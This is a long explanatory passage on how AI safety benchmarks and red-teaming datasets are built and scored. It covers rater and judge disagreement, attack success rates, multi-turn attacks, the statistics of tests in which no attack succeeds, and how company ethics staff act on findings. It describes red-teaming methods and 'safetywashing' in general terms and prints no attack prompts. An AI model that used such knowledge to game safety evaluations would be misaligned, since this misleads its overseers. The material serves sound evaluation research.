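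Model B is safer if the first rater is right, and Model A is safer otherwise. With only 100 requests, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, but the same proportions in a test of 10,000 would produce the same conflict. The kappa of 0.6 doesn't resolve it, because kappa describes the raters and would be the same whatever the models did. If the developer calculates agreement after dropping the disputed requests, it will always be perfect. Readers who are told that the raters agreed therefore need to know whether the developer measured agreement before or after dropping those requests.

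Any response to one of the 20 disputed requests is wrong according to one of the two raters, so Model A's average failure rate across the raters would have been 14 per cent however it had handled them. It would be harsh to blame the model for all of that. But the 5 per cent failure rate covers only clear-cut requests, and users also send unclear ones.

In *DisaBench*, annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 items. The harm rate among the items they agreed on was 17.5 per cent. A fifth rater then labelled 57 of the disputed items harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall rate to 23.6 per cent. The disputed items were therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled harmful as the agreed ones. The overall rate also depended heavily on this one rater, and could have ranged from about 13 per cent, if every disputed item had been labelled safe, to 40 per cent, if every one had been labelled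 harmful.

Dropping disputed items can also change what a benchmark covers. In *DisaBench*, annotators disputed a third of the items on the denial of human rights, compared with 27 per cent of items overall. Agreement was lowest for pity (a kappa of 0.09) and among the highest for physical harm. A developer who kept only the agreed items would have a test weighted more towards the harms that are easiest to recognise.

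Agreement depends on the choice of items as well as on the raters. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that the researchers chose because a strong automated safety filter had misclassified them. They expected people to disagree about these prompts too. A developer could get a much higher kappa by choosing requests that nobody would argue about, so a low kappa can indicate that the items are difficult and useful.

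### Automated judges

A benchmark can produce more answers than people have time to read, so developers often use a language model to judge them, as the team with the teaching chatbot did. Using a model as the judge does not remove the disagreement among raters.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Three automated judges scored the same responses and classed, on average, 14, 17 and 20 per cent as harmful. A developer who switched from the strictest judge to the most lenient could report a 30 per cent fall in harmful answers without changing the chatbot. The three averages are fairly close, but the judges often disagreed about individual answers, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, and each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. A developer who compares only the judges' totals would miss these differences.

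Judges from the same family of models also differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 per cent of the samples they rated from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared combinations of prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks, found that the scoring method affected the results more than the set of prompts did, and that model rankings were unstable in the middle of the table. A claim that names the benchmark but not the judge may therefore leave out the choice that affects the score more.

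Some automated judges do match human raters well. For AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, the developers compared their automated judge with human raters and obtained a kappa of 0.86. This is good evidence that the judge applied the developers' definitions as intended, but not that the definitions were right.

Agreement figures can be hard to use. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. The Kenyan newspaper The Star reported in *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) that the experts who rated the responses agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If that is raw agreement, it needs correcting for chance. At 74 per cent agreement,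 kappa, which makes that correction, would be about 0.48 if each expert disapproved of half the responses, but only about 0.19 if each disapproved of a fifth.

Even if the lower figure is right, the improvement could still be real. Random mistakes by the expert raters affect the scores of both the old and new models, and tend to make a real difference between them look smaller. A bias shared by the experts would be more serious, because greater agreement among them would not reveal it. They could all agree that the new responses were better by the company's standard while users in distress found them unhelpful.

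### What developers of 210 benchmarks reported

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded what each one tested and what its developers said about its limits. Of these, 81 per cent tested only for risks their developers already understood, mostly with prepared prompts, and 68 per cent used a single question and answer. A single exchange would not show someone being gradually talked into something over a month of conversation.

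The review reports that 66 per cent of the benchmarks "did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover". According to its appendix, the reviewers were checking whether developers said which risks their benchmark did *not* cover. The 66 per cent also includes many benchmarks that the reviewers coded as doing this in part. The omission still matters, because a reader who sees no list of exclusions may assume that there are few, but it is a lesser failing than not naming the risk under test, which is what the quoted wording seems to describe.

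Li and colleagues also cite the review as showing that 94 per cent of benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about the labels of their items, often by excluding borderline cases. The review's own claim is broader. Yu and colleagues counted a benchmark if its developers identified any source of uncertainty, such as the choice of samples or a model's tendency to answer the same question differently on different days. A developer who never mentioned disagreement among raters could therefore be among the 94 per cent. The acknowledgement was typically a disclaimer. The review discusses voting schemes and agreement statistics as remedies but gives no figure for how many developers drop disputed items. Within a year, the finding that most developers acknowledge some uncertainty had become a more specific claim than the review's count supports.

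Most developers wrote something about uncertainty, but it seldom affected the headline score. In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate, which developers typically reported without a margin of error. A pass rate is easy to calculate and compare, but it counts a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each, so a model can improve its rate just by becoming more polite.

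Grading the severity of failures would help, but it requires further judgements that can also be wrong. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks had separate levels for the severity of harm, and developers based those levels on earlier research, industry standards or published policies in only 14 cases. In the other 22, they relied on their own opinion or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. A scale from 1 to 5 adds little useful precision over pass or fail if nobody can explain why one answer scores 3 and another 4.

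A pass rate also says nothing about how often people make the requests in question. Yu and colleagues took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused harmful requests on AIR 2024 and multiplied the share it did not refuse by the frequency of such requests in a large log of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused about 81 per cent of requests for sexual content and 85 per cent of those for violent or extremist content, so the two look much alike on a leaderboard. But because users asked for sexual content far more often, the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about 1.15 per cent of all queries for sexual content and 0.12 per cent for violence, roughly a tenfold difference. (These are the figures in the paper's appendix; a table in the main text swaps the two categories.)

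This calculation assumes that real users phrase their requests like the benchmark's prompts, and the people in the log may not be typical. It also gives a request for erotica that the model doesn't refuse the same weight as one for extremist propaganda. Yu and colleagues use it to show, convincingly, that even rough information about use can change the meaning of a score. In another demonstration, on conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, two recent models each gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for one of them, mostly because Yu and colleagues assumed that far more teenagers used it.

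There is some uncertainty in the review's own counts. One author coded each benchmark, another checked the coding, and they settled disagreements by discussion, much as the university developer did with his experts. They describe the counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements. That seems right for categories such as "known risk", on which two careful readers could easily differ. A gap of a few percentage points between two of the review's figures should not be treated as meaningful.

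### After publication

The developers in Li and colleagues' study generally did not know who used their work. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but he still could not tell whether any company had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving the benchmark, but without feedback he saw little reason to.

Only the most experienced of the five updated his benchmark regularly. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, although they knew harmful content changes. For example, bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic became common only recently, and online communities keep finding new ways around filters. The university developer said an update would require new data, which he found hard to get. So a company can run a benchmark correctly and still be testing for the dangers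 of a few years ago.

The industry participants did not use published benchmarks to decide whether their own products were safe. They described internal tests that drew on red-teaming, user logs and complaints, and that changed with the product. This is probably the more sensible way to find problems in a particular product, but outsiders cannot examine the tests. If the public score played no part in the company's decision, readers are mistaken to treat it as the company's reason for thinking the product safe.

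An earlier study, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), found a similar division in interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against them. Researchers were often content with a better score, because it showed progress and helped to get a paper published. People who worked on products or policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and few thought a benchmark could tell them. The interviews took place in September 2024 and are best read as history, because developers have since replaced the models and many of the tests.

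Hardy and colleagues concluded that a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A scientist who built benchmarks for safety features described colleagues working late before a release because a score had unexpectedly dropped. He also became nervous when people said that a benchmark showed a product was ready to launch, since nobody could know how customers would use it. But one software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark.

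The asymmetry makes sense where it occurs, because a failure gives the team a fault to investigate, while a pass does not show that few faults remain. It also means that the public mostly sees scores from models that were released, since a model stopped by a bad score gets no launch announcement.

Safety scores hardly appear in launch announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. In 112 of them, the developer highlighted at least one benchmark. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks, none of which tested for safety problems or bias. Of these, 146 (63.2 per cent) were each used by only one developer, which leaves customers with little basis for comparing rival models.

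This is an analysis of documents, so it can't show what the developers tested privately or why they chose the scores they did. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, where developers usually put safety results. The 63.2 per cent therefore reflects how companies advertise what their models can do, mostly in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Safety testing may be more or less fragmented than that.

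Two of the study's other findings may well apply to safety scores. First, developers described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that cited it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under "reasoning" or "cost-efficient intelligence". Second, developers kept using tests after others had found errors in them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the announcements that cited the test in 2025 came after that report.

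### Why scores carry authority

People had good reasons to start trusting benchmarks. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history in the early 1960s, when engineers teaching computers to read handwriting each tested their methods on their own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 characters from 50 people and tried the rival methods on them. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy, scored 19.6 per cent on the new data. Other laboratories asked for copies of the data and adopted it as a standard, although one of its makers, Highleyman, had called it incomplete and temporary. In the 1970s, American funders lost confidence in AI researchers who had promised too much. When the defence research agency DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1986, it introduced shared tasks with numerical scores, which officials could follow even if they could not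 judge the research themselves. A separate government institute ran the tests.

The fall from 78.4 to 19.6 per cent is a strong argument for benchmarks, because without the shared data the inventors' figure might have gone unchallenged. A company that tests its model only on questions it chose itself is in a similar position today. The developer who valued disagreement among raters also wanted safety benchmarks, to hold companies to account with a measure they had not designed.

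Benchmarks have other practical uses. A team can run one cheaply after every change to a model and catch a new fault the same day. One academic told Hardy and colleagues that his job would be impossible without benchmarks, because with them everybody in the field knows that the others are measuring the same thing. Regulators need common measures too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 100 critical studies, notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

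The same review collects evidence that a score can rise for the wrong reason. One image model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to spot the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Several well-known safety benchmarks for language models also correlate strongly with general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". A more able model may well make fewer harmful mistakes, but a higher score would not show that the developer had done anything about safety in particular, or that the remaining faults were less serious.

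Public accountability also conflicts with keeping a test useful. Outsiders can check the labels only if the developer publishes the items, but published items tend to end up in the training data for new models. The most experienced developer in Li and colleagues' study thought a prompt was valid only until he shared it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. A secret test stays useful longer, but readers have to trust the developer about the quality of the labels.

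DARPA's arrangement suggests a partial solution, in which an independent body keeps the current items private and runs the tests itself. When it retired a set of items, it could publish them with every rater's original labels, including the labels for any items it had dropped, so that outsiders could recalculate the old scores.

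## Red-teaming datasets: deciding what counts as a successful attack

A benchmark developer writes the questions in advance, while a red-teamer can try something else when a model refuses. In practice many red-teamers also build datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful output from a model. They run these against a model, judge the responses and report the attack success rate:

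attack success rate = number of attempts judged successful / number of attempts

If 12 of 400 attempted attacks succeed, the success rate is 3 per cent. Whoever builds the dataset decides which attempts to include, and whoever judges the responses decides which attempts count as successes.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found participants through public datasets and read each person's published work beforehand so they could ask about particular decisions. All the participants had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, one was in high school and only three worked in industry. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how researchers make public datasets, but weak evidence about the red teams inside frontier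 companies.

### Search or detection

Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search for prompts that work, among more combinations of words than anyone could try. One called it "a very hard exploration problem". People who see it this way want a high success rate, wide coverage and variety, because a thousand prompts that differ by a few words add little. The other two participants saw red-teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or answers that contradict each other. They started with labelled examples of bad content and scored their work against the labels, using measures such as F1, which combines precision and recall.

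An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model, so it can rise when the attacker gets better at finding weak points, even if the model hasn't changed. A detection score can show how reliably a program recognises hate speech, but not how easily a user could get a model to produce it.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the search view to training in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. That fits the vocabulary, but only four participants described their field as machine learning or reinforcement learning. Fourteen named language models or language processing, so at least 12 of the 20 searchers came from language research. The field's incentives may explain the search view better. The researchers note that participants valued finding new ways to break a model as a technical contribution, and a new method with a higher success rate makes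 a publishable paper.

Nineteen participants worked only on single exchanges of one prompt and one response. The three who studied longer conversations were the only two who saw red-teaming as detection and one who saw it as search. The reasons for this in the interviews are mostly indirect. There are already too many possible single prompts to search, each further turn multiplies the possibilities, and participants paid for each query to a commercial model. Some also chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison, so the habit of testing single requests passes from one paper to the next.

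A success rate based on single exchanges probably understates how often a persistent user could succeed. One participant said that some applications rarely fail on the first turn but fail much more easily later, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns. However, single-turn and multi-turn rates are hard to compare, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances and some of the increase comes from trying more often.

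### Inherited categories of harm

Two participants took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 requests published in 2023. Another took his from BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 categories of harm. The study counts two of these three among the 12 people who created their own datasets, so creating a dataset does not always involve a new decision about what is harmful. Others filtered their prompts with a company's moderation software and so adopted its definitions. One said he had inherited his definition of toxicity from an earlier paper.

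Participants made choices within these limits. One kept mostly requests for illegal advice, because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of test prompts, because he disagreed with how its makers labelled them. A team that studied stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

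Choices like these change the attack success rate even if every response is judged correctly. Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of requests about crime and 20 per cent of requests for misinformation. A dataset with nine crime requests for every misinformation request gives a success rate of 3.8 per cent. If the two are equally common, the rate is 11 per cent.

Some datasets also contain requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke their providers' rules. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, and considered seven others borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over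 80 per cent in this category for two OpenAI models, as a sign that the company's prohibition was failing, but most of those successes may have been acceptable answers.

Published papers show the same pattern of borrowing. The two lead interviewers followed up their study with a review of 76 red-teaming papers (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026, *What Counts as Attack Success?*). The review found that only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted an existing definition or relied on the software used to evaluate the responses.

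### People and programs as judges

Most participants trusted human judgement more than software, but only eight reported using people to evaluate any of their results. One said that evaluators were "really hard to recruit". Another had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Those who did use people often relied on students or colleagues, and most described no particular criteria for choosing them.

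Some attacks are hard for any judge to classify. A model may agree to give instructions for a weapon but then produce fictional ones that could not work. It may also refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. One researcher working abroad was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from that at home. Participants recognised that some of these questions needed specialists, but none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Microsoft's red team does consult such experts. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that automated judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

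Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by giving eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses to one method of attack, 520 from each of two older Meta models. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

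Llama 3 looked safer when scored by the HarmBench classifier and more dangerous when scored by the moderation tool, while the researcher saw little difference. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The moderation tool scores each response without the request, and 32 of the roughly 40 Llama 3 responses it flagged appear to have been refusals, which it flagged by mistake. Most of these refusals mentioned bombs or other weapons. The classifier missed 14 responses to requests for fake news and similar misinformation. Some of these misses may depend on how misinformation is defined, since judges disagreed about whether an absurd fake news story was misinformation or parody.

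Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher's labels are one person's opinion. Their results also show some agreement among the eight judges, who all gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses and all found a second method of attack far more effective than the first. A large difference can therefore hold whichever judge is used, but a gap of a few percentage points between two models may depend on the choice of judge.

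Some disagreements are larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one class of attacks had a mean success rate of 96.0 per cent when they checked responses for keywords, and 2.7 per cent when a language model applied stricter scoring instructions.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented company's red team writes 100 requests for dangerous advice about medicines and tries each one five times, for a total of 500 attempts. An automated judge marks 20 responses, from 12 of the requests, as successful attacks. A pharmacist then reads the 20 responses and finds that eight are too garbled to hurt anyone. The other 12 responses come from six requests.

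| What the team counts | The judge's verdicts | The pharmacist's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 500 | 20 (4%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Requests that succeeded at least once, out of 100 | 12 (12%) | 6 (6%) |

The company could call any of these four figures its attack success rate. An engineer who wants to know how often a bad answer appears would count the attempts. Someone worried about users who ask again after a refusal would count the requests. The lowest figure is a fifth of the highest, and a reader who sees only "attack success rate" cannot tell which one the company chose.

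If a request counts as a success when any try works, the success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. For a request with probability *p* of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 1 per cent per try, that is about 5 per cent for five tries and 98 per cent for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which researchers allowed their own method 392 responses per request and a rival method one. The reported success rates were 89 and 31 per cent. Even if both rates are accurate, they do not show which method is better.

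Judges' mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. On average, the reported success rate is the percentage of responses that are harmful and caught by the judge, plus the percentage that are harmless but wrongly flagged. Suppose 1 per cent of responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others. The reported rate will be about 3.9 per cent (0.9 + 2.97), and roughly three quarters of the reported successes will be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags more responses from one model than from another can also make two equally safe models look different.

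### When no attack succeeds

A red team that tries 300 unrelated prompts without success has an observed success rate of zero, but other prompts may still succeed occasionally. If each prompt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent. When no prompt succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

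The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the team tried, and it assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 are really 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the team has in effect made 30 attempts and the bound is nearer 10 per cent. Rewordings are usually less alike than that. To adjust for partial similarity, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent prompts, and the bound is roughly 1.9 per cent. A participant who had worked with BeaverTails told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that most of its sentences reworded the same harmful action.

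Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each, partly to estimate how often a harmful model would pass without giving a single harmful response. The table shows these estimates for a suite the size of AdvBench and the number of independent prompts that would keep the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent.

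| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A perfect result is therefore almost no evidence against a rare fault, though it is good evidence against a common one. For some harms, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a rare fault could matter most. Showing that a new model is better than an old one is even harder. A developer would need 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harmful responses from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With the eight suites, the chance would range from 15 to 59 per cent.

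Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend tests against critics who consider them close to worthless. If the question is whether a model's rate of harmful responses is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, a model with the lower rate is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful responses to 520 prompts. That result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

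The analysis is mostly calculation, since Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of items from each suite. One of the suites measures needless refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion that current suites are adequate for common harms also depends on the prompts being independent and resembling what people really send, and neither can be assumed. In a separate comparison with 9,089 real chatbot queries, prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the prompts match real attackers' requests.

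Published figures can also measure something other than what readers care about. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The company reported four bad cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent. But users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were bad. If it counted a prompt as bad when at least one of its five responses was bad, the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent.

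Kaur argues that when a person adapts to each refusal, the whole campaign is one attempt, however many messages it contains. A failed campaign can still be informative if the team knows how often it succeeds against both unsafe and acceptable models. Suppose a team can break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Its failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it can break still 90 per cent of unsafe models but 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model, and is weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

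### Instructions to red-teamers

Red-teamers usually work from written instructions, which can affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were only to make the AI behave badly, while others covered a single area of risk, divided into categories.

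The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried each prompt on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single automated judge scored the responses.

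| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm. The success rate for physical harm fell steadily as detail increased, from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent, but the rate for psychological harm was highest with the most detailed instructions, at 22.7 per cent. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. What a red team is asked to do can therefore affect its result almost as much as which model it tests.

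The findings on the kind of harm and the level of detail are firmer than those on examples and definitions, because the researchers varied the first two themselves, while the examples and definitions came with the five original documents. For examples and definitions, the 20,812 results therefore compare only five texts. The statistical model allows for differences between the documents, but it has only five documents to estimate them from. The main patterns recurred when a frontier model served as the attacker and as the target, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one weak attacker. No people took part, so the effect on human red-teamers is still unknown.

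If the result on definitions holds, it gives companies an awkward incentive to define harm carefully for their red-teamers. A company that did so could report a lower attack success rate than a careless competitor with an identical model, or present the lower rate as progress. Wan and colleagues want researchers to state what they count as harmful. A team could do this without changing the attackers' instructions, by publishing the definition and giving it to the judges.

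### Finding faults and certifying safety

Many practitioners would reply that red-teaming was never meant to produce a safety score. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who had tested more than 100 Microsoft products by October 2024, distinguish it from safety benchmarking, which other teams at the company carry out. They look for faults in a particular product and for kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation, they played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. The scenario had no attacker, and they think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when someone sets out to get it. They also say that securing AI systems will never be finished, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive.

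Chouldechova and colleagues accept much of this. They describe some red-teaming as an "existence proof" and do not apply their criticism of success rates to it. One harmful response that a team can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, even if the prompt is unrepresentative. A developer needs the transcript more than the success rate to fix the fault.

The reply is a good defence of looking for faults, but not of how researchers commonly report the results. In the review by Wan and colleagues, 66 of the 76 papers gave an attack success rate. Even Microsoft's team uses automated tests partly to estimate how likely a failure is. Red-teaming can also give readers an assurance that nobody intended. According to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety to mean that it will be safe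 afterwards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) had already warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

When a developer fixes the faults and runs the same prompts again, the attack success rate usually falls. This is evidence that the fixes work on those prompts, but finding out whether similar faults remain requires new prompts, preferably from people who have not seen the old ones. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes, from interviews, companies that treat red-teaming as the last check before release. Such companies may have little time to test with new prompts.

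## Safety and ethics staff inside companies: what happens to a finding

A tester who finds a fault seldom has the power to fix it. The invented company's red team could show that six of its requests led the model to give dangerous advice about medicines, but someone else would have to retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. Social researchers have interviewed safety and ethics staff about what happens after a fault is reported. The accounts come mostly from the people who raised the faults, and much less from the managers who had to weigh them against a launch date.

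Two of the main studies describe companies as they were in 2023 or earlier. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 ethics staff at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023.

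*Organization Matters*, a more recent paper by Ren, Cheon and Li, reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. The interviewees' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. Differences between the American and Chinese accounts may therefore reflect the dates of the studies, the seniority of the staff or the kind of job as much as the country.

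### Who receives a finding and who can delay a release

Ethics staff at the better-organised American companies reviewed products at several checkpoints before release, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. Product teams had to submit risk assessments and test scores. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, some senior leaders read these closely and asked whether a team had picked its most flattering data. Reviewers required essential changes before launch and gave slower repairs a lower priority. At companies without these checkpoints, ethics staff often learned of a new product only because they knew somebody on the team.

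Product managers made most decisions even when there was a formal review. Ethics staff had far more control over measuring a fault than over repairing it, because measuring has little effect on the product team, while a repair can delay a launch or remove a feature. One participant, whose team had built a fairness measure into the company's testing software, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Company lawyers had more power. Another participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives.

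The testers in China often worked beside the engineers who had built the system's defences. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers. Such engineers know best how to repair a fault, but the fault also calls their work into question.

Release checks have probably become more common since 2023. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry staff from 2019 to August 2025. The later studies describe more specialised jobs, oversight boards and compulsory checklists. Most studies involved different people at different companies, so part of the change could come from who took part. Vaast, however, returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners as in 2020, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies gave responsible AI work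 less priority than other AI development. That count covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the neglect has lessened, but the examples run into 2025.

The existence of a board or checklist is weak evidence of how a company handles any particular fault. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked 35 IBM developers to recall recent discussions of risks in their AI agent products. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but the researchers did not directly assess how well these covered the risks specific to agents.

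### Faults described as product problems

Kate, who had held ethics-related jobs at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she thought the words were loaded. Her approach was "I'm here to help you make a better product," which, in her experience, everyone could support.

The new description can change how urgent a fault seems. Suppose the invented company's red team reports the dangerous answers as a problem of "answer quality on medicines". An engineer may fix them just as well under that name, but if the team ranks quality problems by how many users they affect, a rare answer that could kill someone will rank below a common one that is only annoying. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a similar ranking at a social media company, where an engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement.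 The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets.

Staff also had to describe faults in financial terms. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, looked for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by adding some friction. He found no strong enough evidence while he worked there. The company would not change its product unless somebody could prove the harm, and its own data systems made that proof hard to gather.

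Using a milder word for a problem does not always lead a team to overlook it. A product manager for a Chinese school AI system told Ren and colleagues that his team usually called misleading content "not good" instead of "harmful", but still wanted red-teamers to look for it. The weaker term may have helped the team include faults that a strict definition of harm would leave out.

Staff in more recent studies still use business arguments. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers showed they wanted it. Many practitioners warned that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

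### Deadlines and second tests

Eleven participants in *Organization Matters* described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage can mean rebuilding software the company has already paid for.

An applied scientist in the American study joined a high-priority launch with three months to go and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not guarantee that anyone would act on a finding. The scientist also said product teams had not given ethics staff access to a version of the product that matched what customers would use. The staff had to write their own programs to collect its output. A fix that works on a test version may fail in the finished product, and this arrangement made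 such failures harder to catch.

Short deadlines also favour fixes that hide a fault without removing its cause. One firm introduced a company-wide list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products. The list broke other systems, which suggested to Ahlawat and colleagues that nobody had tested it rigorously. At the invented company, a filter for the drug names in the six requests might take an afternoon to write and would pass a repeat of the red team's test. It would also block a nurse's routine question about the same drugs and might miss a misspelt name.

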